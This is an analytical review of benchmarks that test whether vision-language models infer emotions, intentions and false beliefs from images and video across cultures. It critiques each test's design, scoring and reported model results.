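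Gemini's English score may be a little too high. A score out of 400 must be a multiple of 0.25%, but the published figure is 50.28%, which is possible only if at most 362 of the 400 items were counted. Dai and colleagues seem to have left out about 40 items, perhaps because the model gave no usable answer. If those items counted as wrong, the score would be about 45%.

### How much of the low score comes from the test?

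Dai and colleagues wanted only items that people in different cultures would answer differently. To find candidates, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 to answer as native speakers of each language. They dropped an item if the models' majority answer was the same in every language, and favoured the remaining items with the largest differences.

This makes the test harder for reasons that have little to do with culture. When speakers of all seven languages would feel the same emotion about an event, such as relief, the item can pass the filter only if the models got that emotion wrong in at least one language. Two of the three models used to help choose the items also appear in the results.

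The filter could also widen the gap between languages. If models are reliable in English and erratic in Japanese, many of the items with differing guesses will be ones where the Japanese guess was wrong. The filter affects the answer key less, because the key comes from people. But the events are unusually difficult, so Gemini's 41% doesn't measure the share of everyday emotions it understands.

Disagreement between people sets another limit. To measure it, Dai and colleagues had two more native speakers of each language label 70 of the picture items. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.77. Given how common each emotion is, that corresponds to agreement on roughly 73–80% of items. The average pairwise F1 score was lower, between 0.58 and 0.72. One person would therefore probably score between 60% and 80% on CEDAR's pictures,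 far below the 98% people scored on CulturalToM-VQA.

Against that standard, 50% in English is a moderate shortfall and 29% in Japanese is a large one. Human agreement was nearly the same in both languages (alpha was 0.75 for Japanese and 0.76 for English), so it can't explain why the Japanese score is so much lower. People did agree less about questions with pictures than about those without, which may help explain why models did worse on them, though Dai and colleagues attribute that gap to the difficulty of interpreting images.

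Of the 8,162 text-only items across the seven languages, 6,477 had a valid minority label, meaning that some native speakers had chosen an emotion other than the most common one. Dai and colleagues rescored four models on these items, counting either of the two most common labels as correct. GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 0.76 in English and 0.59 in Japanese, so a gap between the two languages remained even with the more lenient scoring.

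The language of the prompt mattered more. On the Japanese picture items, Gemma 3 27B scored 30.5% with Japanese prompts, 39.3% with Arabic ones and 44.1% with English ones. It scored 48.4% on the English items with English prompts, so prompting in English cut the gap between the two sets from 18 points to four. Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the prompt to the culture may bring out stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that Gemma handles the task better in English. The translation of the emotion words may also contribute, since the Japanese option for "contentment", *manzoku*, is closer to "satisfaction". Either way, most of Gemma's shortfall in Japanese is not evidence that it lacks knowledge of how Japanese speakers feel.

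### ArtECulture: what paintings make people feel

Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) chose the items in *ArtECulture* without using models' guesses, so their test gives some idea of whether the low scores depend on CEDAR's filter. It has 6,792 artworks, 56% of them Western, with separate labels from English, Chinese and Arabic speakers. For an image of a person sitting alone watching the moon, Chinese speakers mostly felt sadness, while English and Arabic speakers felt contentment. The labels record only aroused emotion, because annotators reported their own reactions rather than the feelings of the figure in the painting.

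Most of the artworks came from an existing collection, ArtELingo. Chen and colleagues kept the works that had a majority emotion in each of the three annotator groups. They added 1,864 Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indian and Islamic works, each labeled by at least three new annotators per group. There are nine emotion options, including "other". The groups stand for whole language communities, but about 70% of the new English-speaking annotators lived in the UK, and about three-quarters of the new Arabic-speaking annotators lived in Egypt.

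The three groups gave the same label to only 13.6% of the artworks and three different labels to 20.3%. Individuals within a group agreed modestly, with an alpha of about 0.31, but agreement between the groups' majority labels was much lower, at 0.09 on a similar scale. Majority labels should be steadier than individual ones, so if culture made no difference, the groups' majority labels should have agreed more than individuals within a group did. Some of the disagreement could still be noise, because art is ambiguous.

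The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 16 models, along with the average share of annotators who chose their group's majority emotion:

| | English | Chinese | Arabic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.2 | 50.8 | 39.6 | 49.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 51.3 | 33.0 | 47.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.3 | 54.3 | 30.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57.6 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
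| GPT-5.5 | 58.6 | 41.8 | 32.0 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B after training on ArtECulture | 67.2 | 76.9 | 61.6 | 68.5 |
| Annotators who chose the majority emotion | 70.8 | 76.3 | 70.1 | |

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score without extra training, and every model did best on the English labels. Being more capable in general helped only a little. For example, InternVL3.5-8B, a small model from 2025, scored higher overall than GPT-5.5.

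The annotators' figures overstate how well a new viewer would do, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority. The models' scores of nearly 60% on the English labels may therefore be close to an ordinary English speaker's, but their scores on the Arabic labels are probably well below an ordinary Arabic speaker's.

Training on part of the test roughly doubled Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the Chinese labels, so its low score was not a fixed limit. It is less clear what the model learned. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the untrained model notes on what visual concepts, such as the moon, tend to evoke in Chinese viewers. Relevant notes raised its Chinese score from 38.7% to 63.9%, but randomly chosen notes raised it to 55.1%, so about two-thirds of the improvement required no information about the painting. Chen and colleagues think that any notes make the model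 favour emotions common in the answer key.

The trained model's explanations also got worse, even though it had learned which emotion to choose. Native speakers compared its explanations with the untrained model's for 100 artworks, and on the Chinese ones they preferred the untrained model's 76% of the time. One of the trained model's explanations mentioned only that the rocks and trees were very detailed, not why a viewer would feel the emotion.

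As with CEDAR, part of the gap between cultures came from the language of the prompt. Qwen3.6-27B scored 49.6% on the Chinese labels when asked in English and 38.7% when asked in Chinese, even though the prompt named the culture. Switching between English and Arabic made almost no difference on the Arabic labels, so the gap there more likely comes from missing knowledge about the viewers.

Chen and colleagues also ran Qwen3.6-27B on CEDAR's pictures. It scored 44.5% in English but 13.8% in Chinese, about half the score from always answering "contentment". Neither paper includes the strongest models of late 2026.

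### What "models handle emotion" can mean

On CulturalToM-VQA, recent small models correctly answered nearly all of the simplest questions about visible mental states. That is compatible with 41% on CEDAR, partly because CEDAR's answer options are closer in meaning. In the CulturalToM-VQA question about the group of children, "happy" was the only pleasant option. CEDAR's options include happiness, contentment, amusement, relief and awe, and a model gets no credit for picking the wrong one.

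Suppose a model recognises the general kind of emotion, such as pleasant and calm, nine times out of ten, and picks the exact word in half of those cases. It would score 90% on questions whose options are all of different kinds, and 45% on questions that require the exact word. The two tests also selected their material in opposite ways, since CulturalToM-VQA looked for scenes with readable feelings, while CEDAR discarded events that the models thought everyone would feel the same about.

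The evidence that models handle emotion is therefore strongest for displayed emotion, in clear scenes with well-separated options. Even there, models score high without seeing the image, so it is uncertain how much they rely on faces. For aroused emotion, models predict English speakers' reactions moderately well and other groups' reactions usually less well, by an amount that depends heavily on the language of the prompt. Helping someone describe a photograph mainly requires the first ability, while helping someone choose a picture for a condolence card requires the second. A model's skill at reading faces does little to predict whether it will know what white lanterns mean to the family receiving the card.

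There is hardly any evidence about felt emotion. CEDAR has some questions about what a pictured person feels, but the answers are other people's guesses. A proper test would use pictures of people who had reported their own feelings, like the participants who watched the evocative videos. It should include cases where the face is misleading, such as a widow who weeps at the funeral and later says she mostly felt relief.

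## Intention: goals, gestures and indirect communication

"Why is the man holding out the envelope?" has several true answers, and only some of them describe his intention.

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | He is offering an envelope with both hands. |
| Desire | He wants the widow to have less to worry about. |
| Intention | He is trying to give her money. |
| Communicative intention | He wants her to see that he respects the family. |

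A model can recognise an action from the positions of hands and objects. A desire is something a person would like to be the case, whether or not they act on it, while an intention is a goal they are acting on. A man may intend to hand over money while wishing he could keep it. *IntentVLM* (2026) uses IntentQA, a video test whose questions cover what intention explains an act, how an intention leads to an outcome, what someone will do next and what they were trying to do earlier.

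A communicative intention is a goal that a person wants others to recognise. If a man leaves an unsigned envelope of money on a widow's side table, he intends to give her the money but isn't trying to tell her anything. *UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls a communicative intention implicit when the words don't fully state it and the listener has to infer it from expression, behaviour and context.

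Telling irony from lying requires recognizing the speaker's intention. A mourner who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour and one who falsely claims to have liked the dead man both say something untrue, but the first wants people to notice, while the second hopes they won't. A model that only compares words with facts can't tell the two apart.

### The same gesture as a wish and an insult

Some gestures, called emblems, have a precise meaning that people learn from their culture. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of crossed fingers, which are a way to wish someone luck in the United States but can be deeply offensive in parts of Vietnam, particularly to women.

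In a hypothetical photograph, a man crosses his fingers at a woman outside an exam hall in Hanoi. Neither the gesture nor the location is enough to determine what he means. If he is visiting from Chicago, he is probably wishing her luck, even if she takes offence. A local student who grew up on American films might mean the same, since emblems also spread between cultures, as *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement* (2026) points out. His meaning depends most on how he expects her to understand the gesture. An observer therefore has to judge what he thinks she believes, which can't be determined from a country label.

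### Intention in ordinary photographs

In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025) showed four models 30 photographs, mostly from stock-image sites. For each photograph, they asked what the people intended, thought or felt, which visual cues showed it, and what might happen next. They scored the answers by hand against their own descriptions, giving half a point for a partial match. On the first question, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 30, GPT-4o-mini (2024) scored 27.5, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 17, and LLaVA-7B scored 7.5.

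One clear advantage of the test over CulturalToM-VQA is that it used the same question for every photograph, so the wording could not give the answer away. GPT-4 must therefore have got most of its points from the pictures.

However, thirty photographs are too few to give precise scores. GPT-4's 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 74% to 97%, and its half-point difference from GPT-4o-mini is too small to show which model is better. The score also mixes skills, because some of the "intentions" that models recognised, such as frustration and compassion, are emotions. Wen and colleagues also excluded photographs with ambiguous cues, which probably made the test easier than recognising intentions in everyday life.

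None of the four models recognised that someone was cheating in an exam. They described the person as "focused" or "multitasking". A cheat tries to look like everyone else in the room, so the usual reading of the scene doesn't match the person's intention. But this seems to be a single scene, and the models may have missed a small detail, such as where the person was looking. All four also mistook a cassock and stole for graduation robes, which led them to the wrong intention. This shows how a gap in cultural knowledge, here about clothing, can look like a failure to understand people.

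### Can a model infer intention without taking someone's viewpoint?

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on more than 300 problems about intention and Level 2 perspective-taking, which means judging how a thing looks from where someone else is. The models did well on intention and poorly on perspective-taking. Gao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a distinction psychologists draw between understanding people by applying general knowledge about how people behave and understanding them by simulating their situation.

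The two sets of problems might also have differed in difficulty for unrelated reasons. The Omni-Perspective benchmark reduces this risk by building questions at five levels from a single photograph, so comparisons between skills don't depend on which pictures the testers chose. *Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?*, presented at the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, reports results for 61 models on more than 2,200 questions. The questions cover three concepts from the theory-of-mind hierarchy, divided into ten finer kinds of difficulty. The models' results followed the order in which these abilities are thought to build on one another in people, except on Level 2 perspective-taking.

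This makes it likely that models can often name an intention without working out how the scene looks to someone in it. People often can too, since nobody has to imagine the widow's view of the envelope to see that the man is offering it to her. A more demanding scene would show him turning a condolence card around so that the writing faces her. Someone who can't work out how the card looks from her side would have trouble seeing that he intends her to read it. If models failed on such scenes but succeeded on the envelope scene, that would show that their weakness in perspective-taking limits their understanding of intention.

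### Do models judge gestures by their American meanings?

Yerukola and colleagues collected 288 gesture–country pairs across 25 gestures and 85 countries, mostly from sources such as travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies. About five people rated each pair. Raters came from the country's region but not always from the country itself, so other South-East Asians may have helped rate the gestures for Vietnam. A pair counted as offensive if three raters called it rude or worse, or if even one called it hateful.

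The main test for vision-language models paired ten gestures that are harmless or friendly in the US with countries where they are offensive. Each model was given a picture of the gesture and a question such as "Can I use this gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam?", and a yes counted as an error. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (2024) made errors 90.5% of the time and GPT-4o (2024) 82.8%, but Phi-3-Vision (2024) only 12.9%. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that most models default to American meanings.

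The error rates do not establish this because, as with SimpleToM's knowledge questions, the right answer was always no. Models with high error rates might tend to agree with the user, and Phi-3-Vision might have done well because it tends to say no. The sample is also small. The published percentages are consistent with 116 answers per model, probably from 58 gesture–country pairs with two questions each.

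GPT-4o's other results are more consistent with a tendency to agree than with an American bias. When the researchers asked how offensive each gesture was, it flagged 87% of the offensive gesture-country pairs, but also 58% of the harmless ones. For gestures that are harmless in the US but offensive elsewhere, it was right about the other country 87% of the time and about the US only 30% of the time. A model that judged by American meanings would have done better on the US.

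The evidence for an American default is stronger where a system had to choose the gesture itself, because agreeing with the user can't explain those errors. When Yerukola and colleagues described only the gesture's purpose, such as wishing someone luck in Vietnam, the image generators DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 drew the American gesture 84% and 60.5% of the time. The text version of GPT-4 suggested the American gesture in 36% of cases. All these systems date from 2023 or 2024.

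These questions ask what would be acceptable, which is a matter of social norms, rather than what the person in the picture means. A test of intention would need to specify who is making the gesture and for whom.

### Naming a gesture and interpreting it

*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) kept the photographs the same and changed the setting instead of the country. It paired pictures of six hand gestures with descriptions of eight settings, such as a factory floor, a hospital ward and a living room. The model had to name the gesture and choose how a safety system should respond. GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. This score rose only to 56.2% when the researchers replaced the picture with the gesture's name and shape, so recognising the gesture was not the main problem.

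One of the gestures was an extended thumb and little finger, the sign for a phone call. In the answer key, it counts as a request for help when the person is alone in a hospital ward or care home. GPT-4o missed this in 102 of 200 cases, each time choosing the option that no safety action was needed. It seems to have interpreted the sign in its everyday sense in a setting where another meaning was more likely. But the answer key is debatable, since a patient might make the sign because she wants someone to phone her daughter.

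The 4,800 test items contain only 48 separate judgments, one for each pair of gesture and setting, and the paper reports no human score. GPT-4o's 95% confidence interval is 40% to 66%. Kim and colleagues stress that always giving the most common correct answer for each setting would score 58.3% without any picture. But this strategy requires knowing the answer key, which the models never saw, and 58.3% falls within GPT-4o's interval. The gap between naming and interpreting is too large for these problems to explain, but the estimate of its exact size is not reliable.

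### Hints and politeness

The friend who said that the room was a bit hot was making a request without stating it. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, tested requests like this with 45 English and 57 Korean items. Each item has a computer-generated picture, a remark and four possible meanings. The remarks come in three levels, for which the researchers give these examples:

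1. A conventional request: "Can you open the window?"
2. A strong hint: "I wish we had some fresh air."
3. A mild hint: "The air feels stuffy."

To check whether the pictures mattered, the researchers also ran the test with the pictures shuffled, so that each remark came with an unrelated one. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | English | English, wrong picture | Korean | Korean, wrong picture |
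|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (2025) | 93 | 80 | 88 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 82 | 73 | 78 | 65 |
| Qwen3, 8B (2025) | 76 | 69 | 52 | 50 |
| InternVL 3.5, 8B (2025) | 76 | 64 | 49 | 42 |

With the wrong pictures, Gemini 3 answered about six fewer English questions and four fewer Korean ones correctly. Kim, Chung and colleagues interpret this drop as evidence that the task depends on the pictures, but that is true of only a few questions. Gemini 3 kept most of its score even though an unrelated picture could mislead it, so the remark and the four options must often be enough to find the answer.

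Mild hints were hard in both languages. The eight models averaged 85% accuracy on strong hints and 45% on mild ones in English, and 58% and 50% in Korean. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 together scored 70% on mild English hints and 75% on mild Korean ones, so mild hints were no harder in Korean for the strongest models. If the English items are spread evenly across hint levels, each level has only about 15, so all these comparisons are tentative.

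The smaller general-purpose models did much worse in Korean than in English, but the gap may not be cultural. The researchers adapted the English items from published studies, which the models may have seen in training, and wrote the Korean items from scratch. Some of the Korean errors involved food customs or differences between generations. Others involved words that imitate sounds or movements, and these errors are partly a vocabulary problem. HyperCLOVA, a Korean model, scored 78% in English and 79% in Korean.

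Culture also affects what a hint reveals about the speaker's attitude. People in English-speaking countries often make requests indirectly to avoid imposing. Kim, Chung and colleagues cite researchers who argue that politeness in Japanese and Korean depends more on rank, age and status, and that a direct request can be polite if it includes the right honorifics. A model that treats every direct request as blunt could correctly identify what a Korean speaker wants but mistake a respectful request for a rude one.

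Two other tests suggest that models have trouble connecting what they see with what someone says. *VAGUE* (2025) pairs ambiguous requests with 1,677 scenes and finds that models notice the visual cues but fail to use them to work out what the speaker wants. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) tests 30 model configurations on spoken requests in video and finds that they often mistake a conversation between other people for a request to the assistant and respond to it.

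### Irony and unspoken needs

*SarcasmReasoner* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sarcasm in English and Chinese video. The best model without special training, Qwen3-Omni-30B (2025), had a macro-F1 of 63.1 in English and 64.5 in Chinese. Random guessing would give about 50, because half the clips are sarcastic.

Training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on one language helped with the other, but only partly. It scored 52.2 on the Chinese clips with no training, 59.7 after training on English clips and 69.8 after training on Chinese ones. The last ten points may come from learning the habits of a genre rather than cultural differences in sarcasm, because the Chinese clips all come from stand-up comedy, where exaggerated delivery is normal whether or not the speaker is being sarcastic.

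*MemeBridge* (2026) offers a rare comparison between language models and people from another culture. The models often did better than Chinese participants at interpreting American memes. Much of this advantage probably comes from knowledge of the references, which a model can learn from text. When the Chinese participants were wrong, they more often chose a misreading written by a language model than one that Americans had expected of them.

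Recognising an unspoken meaning and responding to it well are also different skills. Pan and colleagues gave 216 video clips of people talking to nine systems that reply through an animated human figure. In one clip, the speaker says "I'm dead" in distress about quitting his job, and the system asks whether he is joking. On a scale from −3 to +3, all nine systems scored above zero for the overall quality of their replies but below zero for responding to needs that people showed through their faces, gaze, head movements or gestures. An automated judge assigned these scores from descriptions of the videos, so they are less direct than human ratings. They also don't show whether a system missed the cue or noticed it and replied badly.

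### The script explanation

A script is the usual course of events in a kind of situation. People holding a knife near vegetables usually intend to cook, so a model that recognises the knife and the vegetables can give the right answer without inferring anything about the person in the picture. On this view, models do well on intention because most test pictures show people following familiar scripts.

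Accuracy on ordinary pictures can't show whether a model reads intentions or only knows scripts. Suppose 95 of 100 photographs follow the script. A model that knows only scripts would score 95%, and so would a model that reads each person's intention correctly 95% of the time. They would differ on the other five photographs, where the first would get none right and the second nearly all. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* makes the same point about pictures of natural scenes, which mostly show familiar combinations.

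Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, therefore generated 400 pictures that reverse the usual roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger or a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. For each picture, the model chose between a description that matched it and one with the usual roles. People scored 94.8%, compared with 89.3% for Grok-4.3, 88.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. Small open models did far worse, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 42.0% and Qwen3-VL-8B at 38.0%.

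Ling and colleagues describe the small models as performing at chance, but with 400 pictures and two options, 42% is reliably below the 50% expected by chance. Qwen2.5-VL chose the familiar description more often than the one that matched the picture. The same model scored 93.9% on CulturalToM-VQA, and almost as much without the photographs.

When stronger models answered from Qwen2.5-VL's description of each picture, accuracy rose to 66%. At least some of Qwen2.5-VL's errors therefore seem to come from defaulting to the usual story even when it had recognized what the picture showed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 38.0% to 64.3%, but Qwen2.5-VL's only to 48.3%.

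These results support the script explanation for small models but weaken it for the strongest ones, which usually answered according to what the picture showed. The evidence about intention is indirect because the questions cover who is doing what to whom, not why. Every picture also reverses the usual roles, so a model that had learned to expect reversals would do well. A better test would pair two photographs of the same kitchen, one of a woman about to slice carrots and the other of her using the knife to open a parcel beside them, and would require correct answers for both.

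Scripts also differ between cultures, but the evidence on this is the thinnest. Wen and colleagues, *SafeGesture* and the role-reversal pictures don't compare cultures. The tests of hints and sarcasm compare two languages but use different material in each. Only *Mind the Gesture* keeps the picture the same and changes the country, but its question is whether the gesture is acceptable, not what the person making it intends. The photograph from Hanoi could fill the gap if testers described the man as a visitor from Chicago in one version and as a local man in another. They would also need to say what he knows about how the woman will take the gesture, because a visitor who has just learned its local meaning may no longer be wishing her luck.

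## False belief: what a picture can show and what models get wrong

In the funeral scene, the widow's son has a false belief because he takes it to be true that the envelope is still in the drawer, although his mother has moved it to her handbag. Other states of mind are easy to confuse with this one, but they would lead him to behave differently:

| The son's state of mind | What he does when he wants the envelope |
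|---|---|
| False belief: he thinks it is still in the drawer | Goes straight to the drawer |
| Ignorance: he has no idea where it is | Asks, or looks around |
| Pretence: he saw the move but acts as if he hadn't, to amuse a child | Opens the drawer with a show of surprise |
| True belief: he saw the move | Goes to the handbag |

Deception is one cause of false belief rather than a separate mental state. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jessica, who tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet. Kevin looks there and finds nothing. His belief was false whether Jessica deceived him or made an honest mistake. She deceived him if she thought the magazine was on the table, but not if she thought it was in the cabinet.

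One story in *CoMMET* tests the same distinction. Leo pockets a gold sticker and tells his teacher that the wind blew it out of the window. The teacher repeats this to Mia, who had won the sticker. Both Leo and the teacher said the same false thing, but only Leo was lying.

Question writers who blur these distinctions can produce "false belief" items that test something else. In CulturalToM-VQA, the prompt template named the task for GPT-4.1 but didn't define it. Al Nazi and colleagues also describe the task in two ways. In one, the picture shows the real situation and the text says what the person doesn't know. In the other, the picture shows behaviour that differs from what the person thinks, which would also cover a mourner hiding her relief. Some of the questions behind the 19–83% range may therefore be about concealment or ignorance.

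### What one photograph can show

People usually form this kind of false belief in stages, but a photograph captures only one moment. It can show where the envelope is now or where it was before, but not both.

A picture can still show a false belief if it shows someone acting on it. In a photograph of a man sitting down while a friend pulls his chair away, we can see where the chair is, that the man is facing the other way, and that he is acting as if the chair were still there. Most mistakes are harder to recognise. If the son has his hand in the drawer while the envelope sticks out of his mother's handbag, he may be looking for the envelope or for a pen.

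Question writers therefore tend to describe the missing earlier events in words. Those words may then be enough to answer the question, and the picture serves mainly to mislead the model by showing what is true rather than what the character believes.

A still picture is more useful when it shows what someone can't see. *CoMMET* takes this approach from the Theory of Mind Booklet, a set of stories that psychologists use with children. In one of the original stories, Marie's father is packing her a snack, and she tells him, "I want the big cookie." The kitchen has three cookies, but her father can see only two from where he stands.

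| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| There are three cookies, and the largest is on a shelf | Words and picture |
| Marie's father can't see the largest cookie | Picture |
| Marie asks for "the big cookie" | Words |
| The medium cookie is the biggest one he can see | Inference |
| He thinks she means the medium cookie, and packs it | Inference |

The father doesn't know about the largest cookie, and his false belief is about which one Marie wants. Most models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered that he would pack the largest. When the testers said that he had packed the medium one and asked why, these models made up reasons, such as that the big one might be too large for a snack. Llama 4 Maverick chose the medium cookie but explained that Marie's mother had said to take the one in the middle, which she hadn't.

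These models did not use the father's view, but their answers don't show why. They may have failed to work out from the picture what he could see, or worked it out but not connected it with Marie's request. Asking them separately which cookies he can see would help tell these explanations apart.

### Stories that unfold in stages

*CoMMET* contains 591 stories with 1,976 questions and 844 pictures. Gemini 3.0 Pro drafted the stories and a related model drew the pictures. Human experts then fixed or replaced about two-thirds of the pictures. The tester tells each story one part at a time, asks open questions along the way, and often gives feedback before moving on. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question correctly.

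In 399 of the stories, the words contain all the necessary information. In the other 192, at least one answer depends on a picture. The table gives the percentage of stories that people and models got entirely right, with pictures provided:

| | Belief (words are enough) | Belief about a belief (words are enough) | What someone perceives (picture needed) | Intention (picture needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
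| People | 84 | 25 | 69 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 98 | 29 | 61 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 96 | 57 | 54 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 94 | 43 | 54 | 29 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 98 | 29 | 49 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 11B (2024) | 64 | 5 | 19 | 10 |

Even GPT-4o gets nearly all simple belief stories right when the text gives enough information. The human figures are rough because they come from eight volunteers, who sometimes overthought a story or left out part of an explanation.

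Every model did worse than people at working out from a picture what someone perceives. The cookie story seems to belong to the intention group, where the best model scored 29%. The drop from 98% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that models have more trouble with a false belief when they must first work out from a picture what the person can see. But the groups contain different stories, so the drop doesn't measure how much relying on a picture lowers the score.

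In one of the stories the second column covers, a boy tells his mother he wants a red race car, then shouts that he would rather have a blue robot, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear. The cars have sold out, so she buys him a robot and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. He is surprised to find the robot in the bag, because he thought she had heard him and meant the robots had sold out. The most common wrong explanation was that the boy believed his mother didn't know he had changed his mind. But unlike the reader, he doesn't know that she didn't hear him.

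People got only a quarter of these stories right, although that figure is probably based on eight attempts. One volunteer lost credit for being unsure whether the mother had bought anything. Claude Opus 4.7's low score in this group may therefore reflect the difficulty of the stories as much as the model's ability. Its result is also unstable. It got 12 of 21 stories right without pictures and 6 of 21 with them.

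In another kind of story, a child looks for an object in one of two places and doesn't find it. When asked where the object really was, models sometimes named a third place or answered that it was unknown. *CoMMET* treats these errors as confusion between belief and reality. They could also be a simpler failure to rule out one of the two places.

### Beliefs in first-person video

Video can show a belief forming, which a photograph can't. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses clips from Ego4D, a collection of videos recorded by people who wore cameras during everyday activities. The tester stops a clip and asks about the wearer's goal, beliefs or next action. For example, someone who has watched the wearer check the oil in a lawn mower can rule out the answer that the wearer thinks the oil is low.

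GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers from people's written descriptions of the clips. It based the right answer on what the wearer did after the clip stopped, and the wrong ones on what happened up to that point. Li and colleagues then dropped questions that language models could usually answer without a description or video, a check that CulturalToM-VQA lacked.

EgoToM's belief questions concern what a person believes about the state of objects or the progress of a task, and most of these beliefs are presumably true. A low score is therefore evidence that a model has trouble inferring beliefs, but not that it has particular trouble with false ones.

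*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models on this test. After watching the last 30 seconds of a clip, people chose the right goal 88% of the time and the right belief 72%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) nearly matched them on goals, with 86.0%, but scored 46.7% on beliefs, where chance is 25%. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B (both 2025) each scored 51.3% on beliefs, and LLaVA-Next-Video-7B (2024) scored 38.9%. The human scores come from four people at Meta, where Li and colleagues work. Since a wearer can hold several beliefs at once and the answer key lists only one, even a careful viewer may not score much above 72%.

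Difficulty recognising what is on the screen doesn't explain the models' scores well. On belief questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored about 53% when given the last 30 seconds of video and 48% when given a written description of them. A description can leave out a clue, such as the wearer reaching for scissors, but the model doesn't have to identify the objects and actions it describes. Most questions also don't seem to require a long memory, because people did just as well with only the last five seconds.

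Liu and colleagues also tried to improve the models from the inside, with a method called VisionToM. It changes the output of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The method has two parts:

- The visual part compares a head's activity on normal video with its activity on video altered to mislead the model.
- The reasoning part compares its activity on right and wrong answers.

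While the model answers new questions, the method pushes a few dozen of the most sensitive heads towards the pattern for normal video and right answers. The model itself needs no retraining. Liu and colleagues used 30% of the questions to find the patterns and tested them on the other 70%. These are the scores on belief questions, in percent:

| Model | Unaided | Visual part only | Reasoning part only | Both |
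|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B (2024) | 38.9 | 39.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 35.6 | 35.6 | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 43.6 | 45.3 | 50.9 | 59.8 |

The visual part alone made almost no difference to how well the two small models answered questions about beliefs, although it helped with questions about goals. LLaVA gained 6.4 points, or about 15 more correct answers out of 234. The largest model gained 16 points, closing more than half of its gap with people.

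The contribution of the reasoning part is less clear. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the right and wrong answers from different information, so the method may have partly learned how right answers on this test tend to be written. But the patterns from EgoToM also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's belief score on a different test, MMToM-QA, from 47.0% to 64.3%. MMToM-QA has two options per question, so the model went from about chance to moderately above it.

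### Seeing, tracking or suppressing the truth

A model that answers that the son will look in the handbag may have misread the scene, lost track of who was in the room, or processed both correctly and still given the object's real location. Liao and colleagues ruled out misreading the scene in an experiment where the model reads a complete list of events instead of watching them.

Researchers adapted 50 stories in which a character sees an object in one place before it moves. Each story has four versions, because the object can move to either of two places and the character either sees the move or misses it. For each version, they asked GPT-4o where the object was and where the character thought it was. It always gave the object's location correctly, but it got the character's belief right only 57% of the time. It got the belief right in all four versions for only 6% of the stories.

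The published scores imply that GPT-4o got at least 29 of the 100 questions wrong when the character saw the move. The character's belief is true in those questions, so trouble ignoring the object's real location would not explain the errors. GPT-4o may have lost track of who saw what, or it may have given the answer that false-belief stories usually call for, as GPT-3.5 did when Ullman made the bag transparent.

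Tests of PIP-ToM, a system that Liao and colleagues built around GPT-4o, give clearer evidence of a suppression problem. The system keeps a separate record of what each character saw, heard and did, and uses the relevant character's record to weigh the possible answers. When the character had missed the object being moved, the system got 99% of the beliefs right with these records and 22% without them. All 78 wrong answers without the records named the object's real location.

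Even this result has two explanations, because a character's record both shows what the character witnessed and keeps the truth from influencing the answer. Without the record, the system may have been unable to work out what the character had seen, or it may have worked this out but still been influenced by the truth. Asking "Did she see it move?" before each belief question would help to separate these explanations.

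Liao and colleagues also examined 121 questions from standard tests that PIP-ToM got right with the records and wrong without them. In 22 of these, the system answered with a fact that the character didn't know. In another 54, such facts seem to have affected the answer less directly, for example by changing how the system explained someone's actions.

Without its records, PIP-ToM failed on most unseen moves, yet it scored 96% on the belief questions in MuMA-ToM, a test about people interacting in simulated homes, and 98% on those in MMToM-QA. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that a system separates what a person knows from what happened.

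MMToM-QA, from 2024, was the first theory-of-mind test to combine video with text. It shows a person searching a simulated home for objects. Al Nazi and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4V did well on true beliefs but consistently failed on false ones. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 answers 98.0% of the belief questions correctly without help, compared with 97.5% for people.

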